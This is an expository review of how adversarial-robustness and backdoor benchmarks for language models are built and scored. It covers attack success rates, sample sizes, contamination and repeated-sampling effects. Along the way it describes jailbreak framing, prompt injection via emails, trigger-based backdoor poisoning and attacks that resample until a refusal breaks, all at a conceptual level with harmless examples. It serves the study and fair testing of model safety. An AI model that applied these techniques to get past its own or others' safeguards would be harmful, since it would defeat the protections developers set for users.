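# Validity and scalability of adversarial robustness and backdoor benchmarks for large language models

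## What these benchmarks measure and how a score is produced

Companies that release large language models usually train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone deliberately tries to break it. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases with a fixed scoring rule. Other benchmarks deal with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has put into a model during training. Both kinds of benchmark mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of test cases on which the attack worked.

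### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a bookshop's chat assistant never to reveal the ending of a novel. The assistant refuses when a customer asks for the ending directly, but reveals it when the customer puts the same question in a story about a librarian who has to check the last page.

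In a prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions in material that the model reads while working for an innocent user. For example, an assistant summarising the morning's email might open a message that tells it to recommend a certain brand of tea. The injection has worked if the summary recommends the tea. The danger is greatest for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, because much of what they read comes from outside sources. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mentions emails and websites among these sources. In its glossary, the US standards institute NIST (2025) also applies "prompt injection" to hostile text from the user, and calls the email case "indirect". The narrower sense is more useful for measurement because it distinguishes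 the attacker from the user.

A backdoor has no effect until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger may be a rare word or a whole sentence. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also lists subtler triggers, such as a grammatical pattern or a writing style. A harmless example is a model that answers cooking questions well but apologises and declines whenever the question contains a particular unusual word. The common way to plant a backdoor is poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the model's training data.

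The three types of benchmark assume different attackers. The attacker may write the prompt, control a document that the model will read, or tamper with the model while it is being made. Backdoor benchmarks test the last case, so they need a different procedure from the other two.

### From a list of requests to a percentage

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) defines a jailbreak benchmark as a set of forbidden requests and a method for scoring the responses. To run one, evaluators first choose requests that the target ought to refuse. The target is the language model, or the whole system around it, that they mean to attack. They then apply an attack, which rewrites each request or adds something to it. Some attacks are fixed templates, while others are programs that search for a wording that works and may need thousands of queries or access to the target's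 internals. The evaluators send the altered requests to the target and collect the responses. A person, a word list, a trained classifier or another language model acts as the judge and labels each response a success or a failure for the attacker. The score is the average of these labels.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write the last step as a formula. For an unwanted behaviour y, an attack method g that produces N test cases x₁ to x_N, a target model f and a judge c:

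ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

The judge's verdict c is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula averages these verdicts, but the result also depends on settings that the formula does not include. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of response the target was allowed to generate could change the ASR by up to 30% under the word-matching judges of earlier papers. Those papers did not use a common length. HarmBench fixes it at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

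Suppose evaluators test the bookshop assistant with 100 questions that each ask for the ending of a novel. They first send each question once, unmodified, and the assistant reveals 4 endings, so the baseline is 4%. They then send each question once using the librarian story, and the judge counts 40 endings, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 40%. This is a one-shot rate because the evaluators drew one response per request. If they had drawn ten and counted a request as broken when any of the ten succeeded, they would have reported a best-of-10 rate, which is usually much higher. Many papers also call that rate the ASR.

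*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name "attack success rate" is also misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed, whereas the figure is normally the share of goals that the attacker reaches. Even if a search program tries five hundred wordings of one question, that question counts only once.

A low ASR is easy to achieve, since an assistant that refuses every request scores 0%. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) therefore pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic and measures how often the model refuses the benign requests. For the bookshop, these would be 100 questions about plots and authors that any customer may ask. If the assistant refused 30 of them, its 40% ASR would look less like partial success at keeping secrets and more like a general tendency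 to refuse that attacks can still get past.

### How a backdoor benchmark differs

In the data-poisoning tests of *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the evaluators implant the backdoor themselves. They train an openly available model further on a mixture of ordinary request-and-answer pairs and altered pairs, in which the request contains the trigger and the answer is the one the attacker wants. The training minimises the error on the ordinary pairs plus a weighted error on the altered ones, so that the model learns the hidden behaviour but still responds normally to requests without the trigger. The evaluators then measure the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger.

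One of the behaviours they plant is the apologetic refusal described above. When Meta's Llama-2-13B-Chat was poisoned with a single-word trigger, it gave this refusal to 91.5% of inputs with the trigger and 0.5% of inputs without it.

Both success rates, with and without the trigger, are necessary. If a model refused every request, its owner would quickly notice, so NIST's definition of a trojan, a near-synonym for a backdoor, requires the trigger to be rare in normal use. Even both rates together can overstate the attack's effect if they aren't compared with the model's behavior before poisoning. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors meant to make models comply with harmful requests. For Mistral-7B-Instruct and the single-word trigger, they report a success rate of 89.8% with the trigger and 57.9% without. The original model already complied about 84% of the time, so poisoning it would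 have gained an attacker only about six percentage points. The effect was much larger on Llama-2-13B-Chat, which complied with 11% to 16% of the requests before poisoning and 90.9% with the trigger afterward.

Evaluators plant the backdoor themselves, so unlike jailbreak testers, they know exactly what the flaw is and what triggers it. This also lets them test detectors by giving each one a mix of poisoned and clean models and counting how many it classifies correctly. However, these tests include only backdoors that researchers have thought of.

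### Reliability, validity and scale

A score such as 40% can be judged on its reliability, scalability and validity. Reliability is how far a measurement comes out the same when the same team or another one repeats it. A developer may care more about scalability, such as whether the procedure is cheap enough to run on thirty models and twenty attacks. Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is claimed to measure. It depends partly on whether the test resembles what real attackers do, which matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the assistant. It also requires that the requests are harmful and that the judge is right.

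If a second team repeated the bookshop test with 100 new questions and got 46%, chance alone could explain the difference from the original 40%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. The same method gives roughly 30% to 50% for 40 successes on 100. The paper also reports avoidable noise in all three parts of the pipeline (datasets, algorithms and evaluation), on top of this sampling error.

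Suppose instead that ten teams run the test and all get 40%, but the judge is a word list that counts any reply without an apology as a success. Someone reads the 40 replies counted as successes and finds that 15 of them give no ending, or the ending of the wrong book. The measurement was reliable but wrong, and more questions would have narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Making a benchmark more scalable tends to make it less valid. It is slow for people to invent attacks for each system and read every response, and Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench around automated attacks because manual testing cannot cover the range of things a model may meet. But automation replaces the attacker with a program and the careful reader with an automated judge. These substitutes have to be tested on each model, since they can be good enough for one and poor for another.

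### What the score is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft explain how these parts fit together by borrowing from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested concepts such as democracy. They separate four levels, which the bookshop test can illustrate.

| Level | What it contains | In the bookshop test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | A loose idea, open to dispute | The assistant keeps endings secret |
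| Threat model | A success criterion, a distribution of goals, and conditions | A reply succeeds if it would spoil the book; the goals are the endings that prying customers want, in the proportions they want them; the attacker is a customer with a chat window and one message |
| Protocol | The actual requests, attack, settings and judge | 100 questions, the librarian story, one response each, a word list |
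| Observed score | The ASR | 40% |

A threat model specifies an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Chouldechova and colleagues use a probabilistic one, in which the quantity of interest is the probability that an attack under the stated conditions meets the success criterion for a goal drawn at random from a distribution of goals. The attack success rate (ASR) estimates that probability. Nobody can apply the ideal success criterion directly, so the judge approximates it, just as the list of 100 questions approximates the distribution of goals.

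Errors can enter between any two levels, but no statistical method can repair a bad step from the first level to the second. To use the paper's own example, a team could define misbehaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it without a single mistake. The definition would be precise and the score accurate, but the result would be useless as a guide to safety. Errors in the later steps are ordinary measurement problems, which evaluators can at least investigate.

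Most ASRs appear in comparisons, for which the paper sets two conditions, explained through a clinical trial. In its example, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new treatment. The arithmetic is the same for two jailbreaks with ASRs of 40% and 65%. Calling the new treatment superior requires an inference about patients in general, not only those enrolled in the trial. It also requires a judgment that three-year survival is the right measure, leaving aside side effects and cost.

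The first condition, conceptual coherence, is that the two quantities being estimated must be comparable. Comparing two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this condition, however large the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues find an equivalent error in well-cited jailbreak papers, which compare a one-shot rate for one attack with a best-of-many rate for another. A subtler case is claiming that a model is "more vulnerable" to requests about one kind of harm than another without checking that the two sets of requests are equally hard. The second condition, measurement validity, is that each ASR must validly measure its own quantity. It fails if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on the other's.

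They differ here from the builders of the earlier benchmarks, who tried to resolve conflicting results by having everyone follow the same procedure. An identical procedure guarantees neither condition. If a developer has trained the newer version of a model on the benchmark's questions, the test no longer measures the same thing in both versions. An identical procedure is also not always required. A test of toxic speech in Canada, for example, needs different materials in English and in French, under one shared definition. Standardisation is still useful for removing discrepancies, as HarmBench did by setting a single response length, but it cannot reveal an error that all the evaluators share.

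Under the framework, evaluators must specify a distribution of attackers' goals, but for most deployed systems outsiders have little idea what that distribution looks like, so validity remains a matter of argument and degree. The paper exempts testing that was never meant to produce a rate, since a single successful jailbreak is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists.

### The main benchmarks since 2023

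The modern line of benchmarks begins in July 2023 with AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues built to test their own attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It had 500 harmful strings, which the attacker had to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, for which any reasonable attempt to comply counted as a success. Other researchers reused the instructions but scored them differently, and in February 2024 Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine incompatible set-ups in the literature. They responded with HarmBench, a set of 510 behaviours on which they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences.

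StrongREJECT, released the same month with 313 requests, made a different criticism, that papers were reporting success rates near 100% for jailbreaks whose output was useless. Its scores are higher for specific and convincing answers. JailbreakBench followed in April with its 200 paired requests, a stated threat model, a public archive of attack prompts and a leaderboard. BackdoorLLM introduced a comparable standard pipeline for backdoors in August.

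Common tests were available, but developers did not always use them. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues surveyed 24 prominent models in late 2024 for *HELM Safety* and found full HarmBench results for only three. They ran all 24 on five safety benchmarks themselves.

Evaluators have since moved towards private test prompts and public rankings. *FORTRESS* (2025) has a public set of 500 adversarial prompts written by human experts and a further private set. Keeping prompts private guards against training on the test but also stops outsiders from inspecting them. The Center for AI Safety now ranks leading models on six tests of high-risk behaviour that it runs itself, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research group FAR.AI, justifies another such ranking on the grounds that laboratories had been describing their safeguards in their own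 terms, mostly by comparison with their own previous model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in ordinary use on AILuminate, an industry benchmark, but every model tested did worse on adversarial prompts.

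## The test requests: what they ask for and how many there are

The requests in a benchmark represent everything the attackers in its threat model might want. No one has a complete list of what attackers might want, so builders usually start from the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Meta, turn each prohibition into a category, and write or collect requests for each one. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five benchmarks built from such policies, including JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

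The builders chose their requests in different ways. The StrongREJECT team kept requests with specific answers that a reader can fact-check. The JailbreakBench team kept behaviours a model can carry out in one written reply. The HarmEval team ran candidates through a toxicity classifier and kept those with high scores, which favours offensive wording. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind AILuminate, hired companies to write single prompts for fixed hazard categories. *AILuminate* (2025) reports that user privacy made it almost impossible to use prompts recorded from real people. For *XSTest* (2023), researchers wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, then changed a few words to get 200 unsafe ones. For example, they changed a question about killing a Python process (a running program) to one about killing a person.

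These choices affect the scores. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the five sets on 13 open models. When they changed the requests but kept the scoring method, the median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 9.9 percentage points. They also checked whether benchmarks rank the models in the same order on categories with the same name. The average rank correlation between benchmarks, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.84 for fraud, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Models' privacy ranks correlated more strongly with their ranks on other categories of the same benchmark (0.69) than with their privacy ranks on other benchmarks. The analysis is exploratory, since they matched categories by label alone, and the benchmarks' different scorers may account for part of the disagreement. Still, a claim that one model protects privacy better than another seems to depend heavily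 on which privacy requests the evaluators used.

### Requests that break no rule

Chouldechova and colleagues read through 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. There were ten requests for each of 16 categories of policy violation, including political campaigning. Even without an attack, these requests "succeeded" at rates from 0.31 on Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, another open model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 0.8 to 0.94.

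Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. The requests in the adult content category included one for tips on using adult dating apps and one for an explanation of how subscription sites work. Answering either breaks no provider's policy on any reasonable reading.

The team compared each of the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy at the time, which prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Eight begin with "can you" or "could you", so a model can answer "yes" without doing the task. One is a request for campaign materials tailored to various demographic groups, but it omits the word "political", and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one clear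 violation, a request for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban.

Another reader might classify some of the seven differently. The policy also forbade "facilitating" these activities, so a strict reader could count general advice on campaigning as a violation.

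Measurement theorists call this a failure of content validity: the items in a test do not represent its subject. Suppose that 30 of the 100 questions in the bookshop test asked for the author's date of birth instead of the ending. The assistant would answer them, a judge that checks for compliance would correctly record that it had complied, and the attack success rate (ASR) would include 30 percentage points from answers that revealed no secret.

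AdvBench and HarmBench have nearly the opposite fault. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that requests in both sets keep repeating phrases such as "without getting caught" that make the criminal intent obvious. Few real attackers write like that, and a model may refuse because of the phrase alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the two sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark requests more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries come from ordinary use, though, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

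### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

AdvBench repeats many of its requests, which reduces the information it provides. The list in circulation has 520 requests, although the original description gives 500. Golchin and Wetter compared every pair and counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to any other passed a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, where 1 means identical, more than 45% were duplicates. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In HarmBench, 16% were duplicates at 0.85. Despite this repetition in AdvBench, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as 520 "distinct" harmful behaviours.

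A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse another. Kaur accounts for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the average number of requests in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 requests provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The family size and correlation are illustrative and were not measured on AdvBench.

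Many researchers now use a 50-request subset of AdvBench that leaves out near-duplicates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and credit the selection to a 2023 paper by Chao and colleagues. The subset avoids repeating nearly identical tests, but each request accounts for two percentage points of the score.

### How many requests a comparison needs

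Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models. On Vicuna 7B, under a language-model judge, two of the attacks each succeeded on 32 of the 50 requests, or 64%. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, treat the 50 requests as random draws from a much larger pool of similar ones. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses Wilson's formula for the 95% confidence interval of such a rate:

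[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. For 32 out of 50, the formula gives an interval of 50.1% to 75.9%, so another 50 requests could easily have produced 54% or 72%. Nguyen and colleagues therefore do not claim that the differences they report are statistically significant.

Comparing two models takes more requests. Suppose that one model's true rate is 64% and another's is 54%, and that evaluators test each on its own random set. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each set needs roughly

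n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

requests, where d is the gap and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². That comes to about 376 per model. With 50 each, the evaluators would detect the gap about one time in six.

Testing both models on the same requests takes fewer requests, because a request that is hard to break on one model is often hard to break on the other, and only the requests on which the models differ show which is safer. If s is the share of requests on which they differ, the formula becomes n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d². When s is 20%, about 150 requests are enough.

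The significance test for this design is McNemar's. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) uses it to compare ten guardrail models, classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content. The statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of requests that broke only the first model and c is the number that broke only the second. Suppose an attack breaks the first model on 96 of 150 requests and the second on 82, with 22 requests breaking only the first and 8 only the second. The statistic is then 6.5, above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would give p = 0.10 for the same totals, which is not significant at that level.

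Published comparisons often have too few requests for this. Beyer and colleagues found that the usual safety sets contain 100 to 500 requests and that some papers use as few as 40 or 50. They re-examined a claim that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better than existing models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They used a published figure to estimate how o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done on two public sets, XSTest with 250 prompts and StrongREJECT with 313. The difference on XSTest was not significant (p ≈ 0.12), so the public results alone could not support the claim. They had only totals, and a paired test might have detected a significant difference. They still accept the original conclusion because it also rested on larger internal datasets. More requests would not remove the other noise they describe, from judges and from differences in how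 researchers implement attacks.

*GuidedBench* (2025) defends using only 200 requests because some attacks need many queries per request and precision improves slowly beyond about 100 requests. It reports an average 95% interval 6.21 points wide and argues that this is enough because jailbreaks usually differ by more than ten points. A rate near 50% calculated from yes-or-no scores has a wider interval, about 14 points at 200 requests. Testing the 64% and 54% models on 200 separate requests each would detect the ten-point gap only about half the time. Testing both on the same 200 would detect it about 90% of the time if their results differed on a fifth of the requests.

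Repeating a request adds less information than adding a new one, because the outcomes of repeated runs are correlated. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, has about 252 observations per model and condition, which would be enough to detect differences of 10 to 13 points if the observations were independent. But they include three runs of each configuration. With only one run of each, 13 of the study's 16 significant comparisons remained significant.

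Comparing models that seldom fail takes many more requests. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 requests per model by the unpaired formula. Kaur calculates that a test the size of AdvBench would detect it 22.6% of the time. A clean result on a single model is more informative. If a model has no failures in 520 independent requests, its failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. That limit applies only to requests like those on the list, and it assumes independence, which AdvBench's near-duplicates violate.

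### Leaked requests and private ones

A public list of test requests can end up in a model's training data. If the model is trained on the harmful requests together with refusals, its ASR falls, and it looks safer than it would on new requests.

Researchers sometimes openly train models on requests from these tests. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) trains models to refuse using 250 requests from AdvBench, almost half the list. Before testing on HarmBench, the researchers compared its requests with these 250 and found no duplicates, but some had related aims. In other cases the overlap is accidental. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that a corpus of safety training text overlapped with 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests and 3 of XSTest's 200 unsafe ones. The same corpus overlapped with 196 of 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails set, 185 of them word for word.

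The largest measured effects come from classifiers that screen prompts. In Young's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The smallest drop, for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, was 6.5 points. Young suspects that public test prompts had entered the training data. But many of the new prompts also presented harmful requests more subtly, as business or research questions, so the drop may partly reflect their difficulty.

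*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score (a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms) of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data, and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 requests. *GuardNet* attributes this to memorisation. But JailbreakBench's requests are plain questions and instructions with no attack added, so a detector built to spot injected instructions might miss them.

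Neither result shows how far leakage has lowered the ASRs of leading chat models. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato explain in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that probing a model through its interface cannot prove that a text was absent from its training data, so outsiders cannot settle the question for closed models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that even a benchmark that is clean today may be in a later web crawl.

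Private requests stay out of training data as long as nobody leaks them. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping requests private prevents only one of five ways a model can get a misleading score. Another is familiarity with a pattern. A model that has learned to refuse anything with AdvBench's blatant phrasing will do well on a private set in the same style. They suggest deciding in advance on changes that don't affect the point of each item, such as new names or numbers, and reporting scores on both the original and changed versions.

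However, outsiders cannot read private requests. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that the dating-app question was harmless only because Chu and colleagues had published it, and outsiders cannot repeat the internal tests behind the o1 claim. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general trade-off, in which stronger protection makes a benchmark less usable. A trusted third party can run private tests on everyone's models, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that relying on one creates bottlenecks.

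Two benchmarks offer partial solutions. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biology prompts, withholds the prompts but publishes a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Researchers who obtain a prompt through approved channels can use the hash to confirm that it is the original, but others cannot use it to judge whether the prompt deserves a refusal. FORTRESS has one public set of requests and one private set, so outsiders can judge the quality of the public requests. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, it has probably learned the public requests, provided that the two sets are equally hard.

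## How the number of attempts changes the success rate

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again. Most language models choose each word partly at random, so a prompt that fails nine times may work on the tenth. A best-of-K rate, which counts a prompt as successful if any of K responses succeeds, can therefore be far above the one-shot rate.

Papers use very different values of K. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual set-ups. GCG, the search program that Zou and colleagues introduced with AdvBench, normally ends with one response per request. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt, can use up to 90 responses, and Best-of-N, which makes random changes to the prompt, can use up to 10,000.

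### Why equal one-shot rates can hide different risks

Suppose that each response to a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K responses fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A benchmark's best-of-K rate is the average of this quantity over its requests, so it depends on how p varies between requests as well as on the average p. The table shows three imaginary versions of the bookshop assistant, each with a one-shot rate of 2%.

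| Chance of revealing an ending | 1 response | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every question | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% on half the questions, never on the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| Always on 2% of the questions, never on the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A one-shot test cannot distinguish these assistants, but a customer who keeps asking would get almost every ending from the first and hardly any from the third. The first and third rows are the extremes of the possible range. For a one-shot rate m, the best-of-K rate lies between m and 1 − (1 − m)^K, and it reaches the upper limit only when every request is equally hard.

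Real models fall in between. Beyer and colleagues sent 100 HarmBench requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without any attack, at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the choice of words is, and at 0 the model always takes the most likely word.) The success rate with one response per request was 12%. If all the requests had been equally hard, ten responses each would have produced at least one harmful response for 72% of them. The actual figure was 31%, and it reached only 61% with 1,000 responses each.

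Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in Best-of-N attacks on leading models of the time, using 159 HarmBench requests. For any single request, the chance of failing every time shrank exponentially as K grew. The average over all requests improved much more slowly, following a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ aK^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between models. When the ASR is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of requests still unbroken. The slowdown comes from requests with a tiny p, which remain unbroken long after the others have been broken. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the distribution of p also follows a power law near zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request broke within the budget, leaving no hard cases to slow the curve.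 *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the spread of p to predict the results of large budgets from small samples.

The formula does not apply to attacks that use failed attempts to improve later ones, because the later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. It also fails when the attempts are too similar. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 responses per request were effectively one attempt repeated, because one method sent the same prompt each time to a target running at temperature 0. The responses looked normal when read one by one. To detect this problem, the paper recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number drawn and reporting the median, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main results.

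### 392 responses against one

One of the mismatched comparisons Chouldechova and colleagues found is in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. The paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that keeps the request unchanged and varies the model's text-generation settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the paper reported an ASR of 0.89 for this attack and 0.31 for GCG.

For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate classifier judged it. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of search and then drew one response using the final prompt. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 success rate is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while GCG's 0.31 is a single-attempt rate. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Generation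 Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using prompts from the intermediate steps of its search.

To test whether the settings themselves mattered, they also drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered p for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancel out in the one-shot rate, but even a small p is enough to produce a success when there are 49 attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect of their own.

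The large comparison by Chu and colleagues has a related problem, because it gave 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts per request but gave the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu's 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0 and got an ASR of 0.83. The best jailbreak in Chu's study reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6.

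The two figures come from different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to mostly agree, but there are reasons to think 0.83 is too high. They used Huang's classifier, and in a later experiment by Nguyen and colleagues that classifier counted 80% of requests as broken where a language-model judge counted 50%. The temperature was also extreme, and Beyer and colleagues found that repeated sampling of Llama 3.1 8B worked best near 1.0 and much less well above it, because the text became incoherent. Many of Chu's requests were also harmless to begin with, though that inflates the jailbreaks' scores too. Even if the true rate is well below 0.83, a study that compares 50 attempts at a jailbreak with one attempt at the plain request has not shown that the jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request.

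### A ranking that reversed with the budget

In an October 2026 comparison on small open models, Nguyen and colleagues at first allowed the attacks different numbers of attempts per request. DeepInception, which places the request in a fixed fictional scenario, got one response per request, while a rewriting attack got up to 25, from five separate searches of five rounds each. On Vicuna 7B, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of the 50 requests and the rewriting attack on 64%, as scored by the language-model judge.

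The team then limited both attacks to five candidate responses by drawing five responses for DeepInception and cutting rewriting to a single search of five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66%, and rewriting's fell to 16%.

Gaps of 32 and 50 points are too large for the choice of 50 requests alone to explain. But the team ran each set-up only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They also changed more than the budget, because running one search instead of five gave rewriting fewer starting points, and each revision depends on the ones before it. The attack also uses the target to rewrite prompts and check for refusals, and the limit of five doesn't count those calls. DeepInception's rise is easier to interpret, since only the number of responses changed. If all the requests had been equally hard, its 32% would have become 85%, so 66% is plausible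 for requests of mixed difficulty.

In a second experiment, the team sent the 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. None of these requests had succeeded in the one-shot test under any judge. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 50% under the language-model judge, 80% and 100% under the other two judges, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

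The earlier score of zero is consistent with this. If p were 0.7% for every request, 100 attempts at each would break about half of them, but a test of 50 requests with one attempt at each would find no successes about 70% of the time. The target is a small model from 2023, however, so the experiment gives little idea of how much repetition would help against current commercial models.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, with independent errors, would report an ASR of 39.5% after 50 attempts per request even if every attempt failed. Beyer and colleagues had two people check 400 responses that their judge had counted as harmful. The two checkers agreed with the judge on 59% of the responses from single-response runs and on 54% of those that were the only apparent success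 among many attempts. The judge was poor in both cases, but a single wrong verdict seldom decided the result because most broken requests had several apparent successes.

### Temperature, system prompt and response length

A benchmark result also depends on how the target generates its responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the sequence of random choices). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

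At temperature 0, the label should never change. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to small rounding differences in the hardware and to the judge, which sometimes labeled the same text differently. Copyright requests were by far the least stable, while no self-harm request was unstable. This may be because safety training gives models less clear guidance on copyright than on self-harm.

A single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many responses 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends one response per request at temperature 0 and three or more at higher temperatures. These samples are enough to find a model's usual behaviour but not its rare failures. If a model refuses a request 19 times out of 20, one response will show a refusal 95% of the time, but an attacker with 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding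 at least once.

A higher temperature does not necessarily make a model comply more often. In Larsen's tests, the compliance rate was lowest (3.0%) at temperature 1.0. Beyer and colleagues found success rates of 16.4% for responses at temperature 0 and 14.1% for randomly sampled ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Testing at temperature 0 may therefore give a reasonable estimate of the success rate for a single attempt, but it cannot show what an attacker would find by asking the same question again.

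The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can change the ASR too. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites *Bag of Tricks*, a 2024 comparison by Xu and colleagues, which found that the system prompt, the model's size and the template that formats the conversation all had material effects. If the bookshop's system prompt forbids discussing endings, a test of the same model without that prompt measures a different target.

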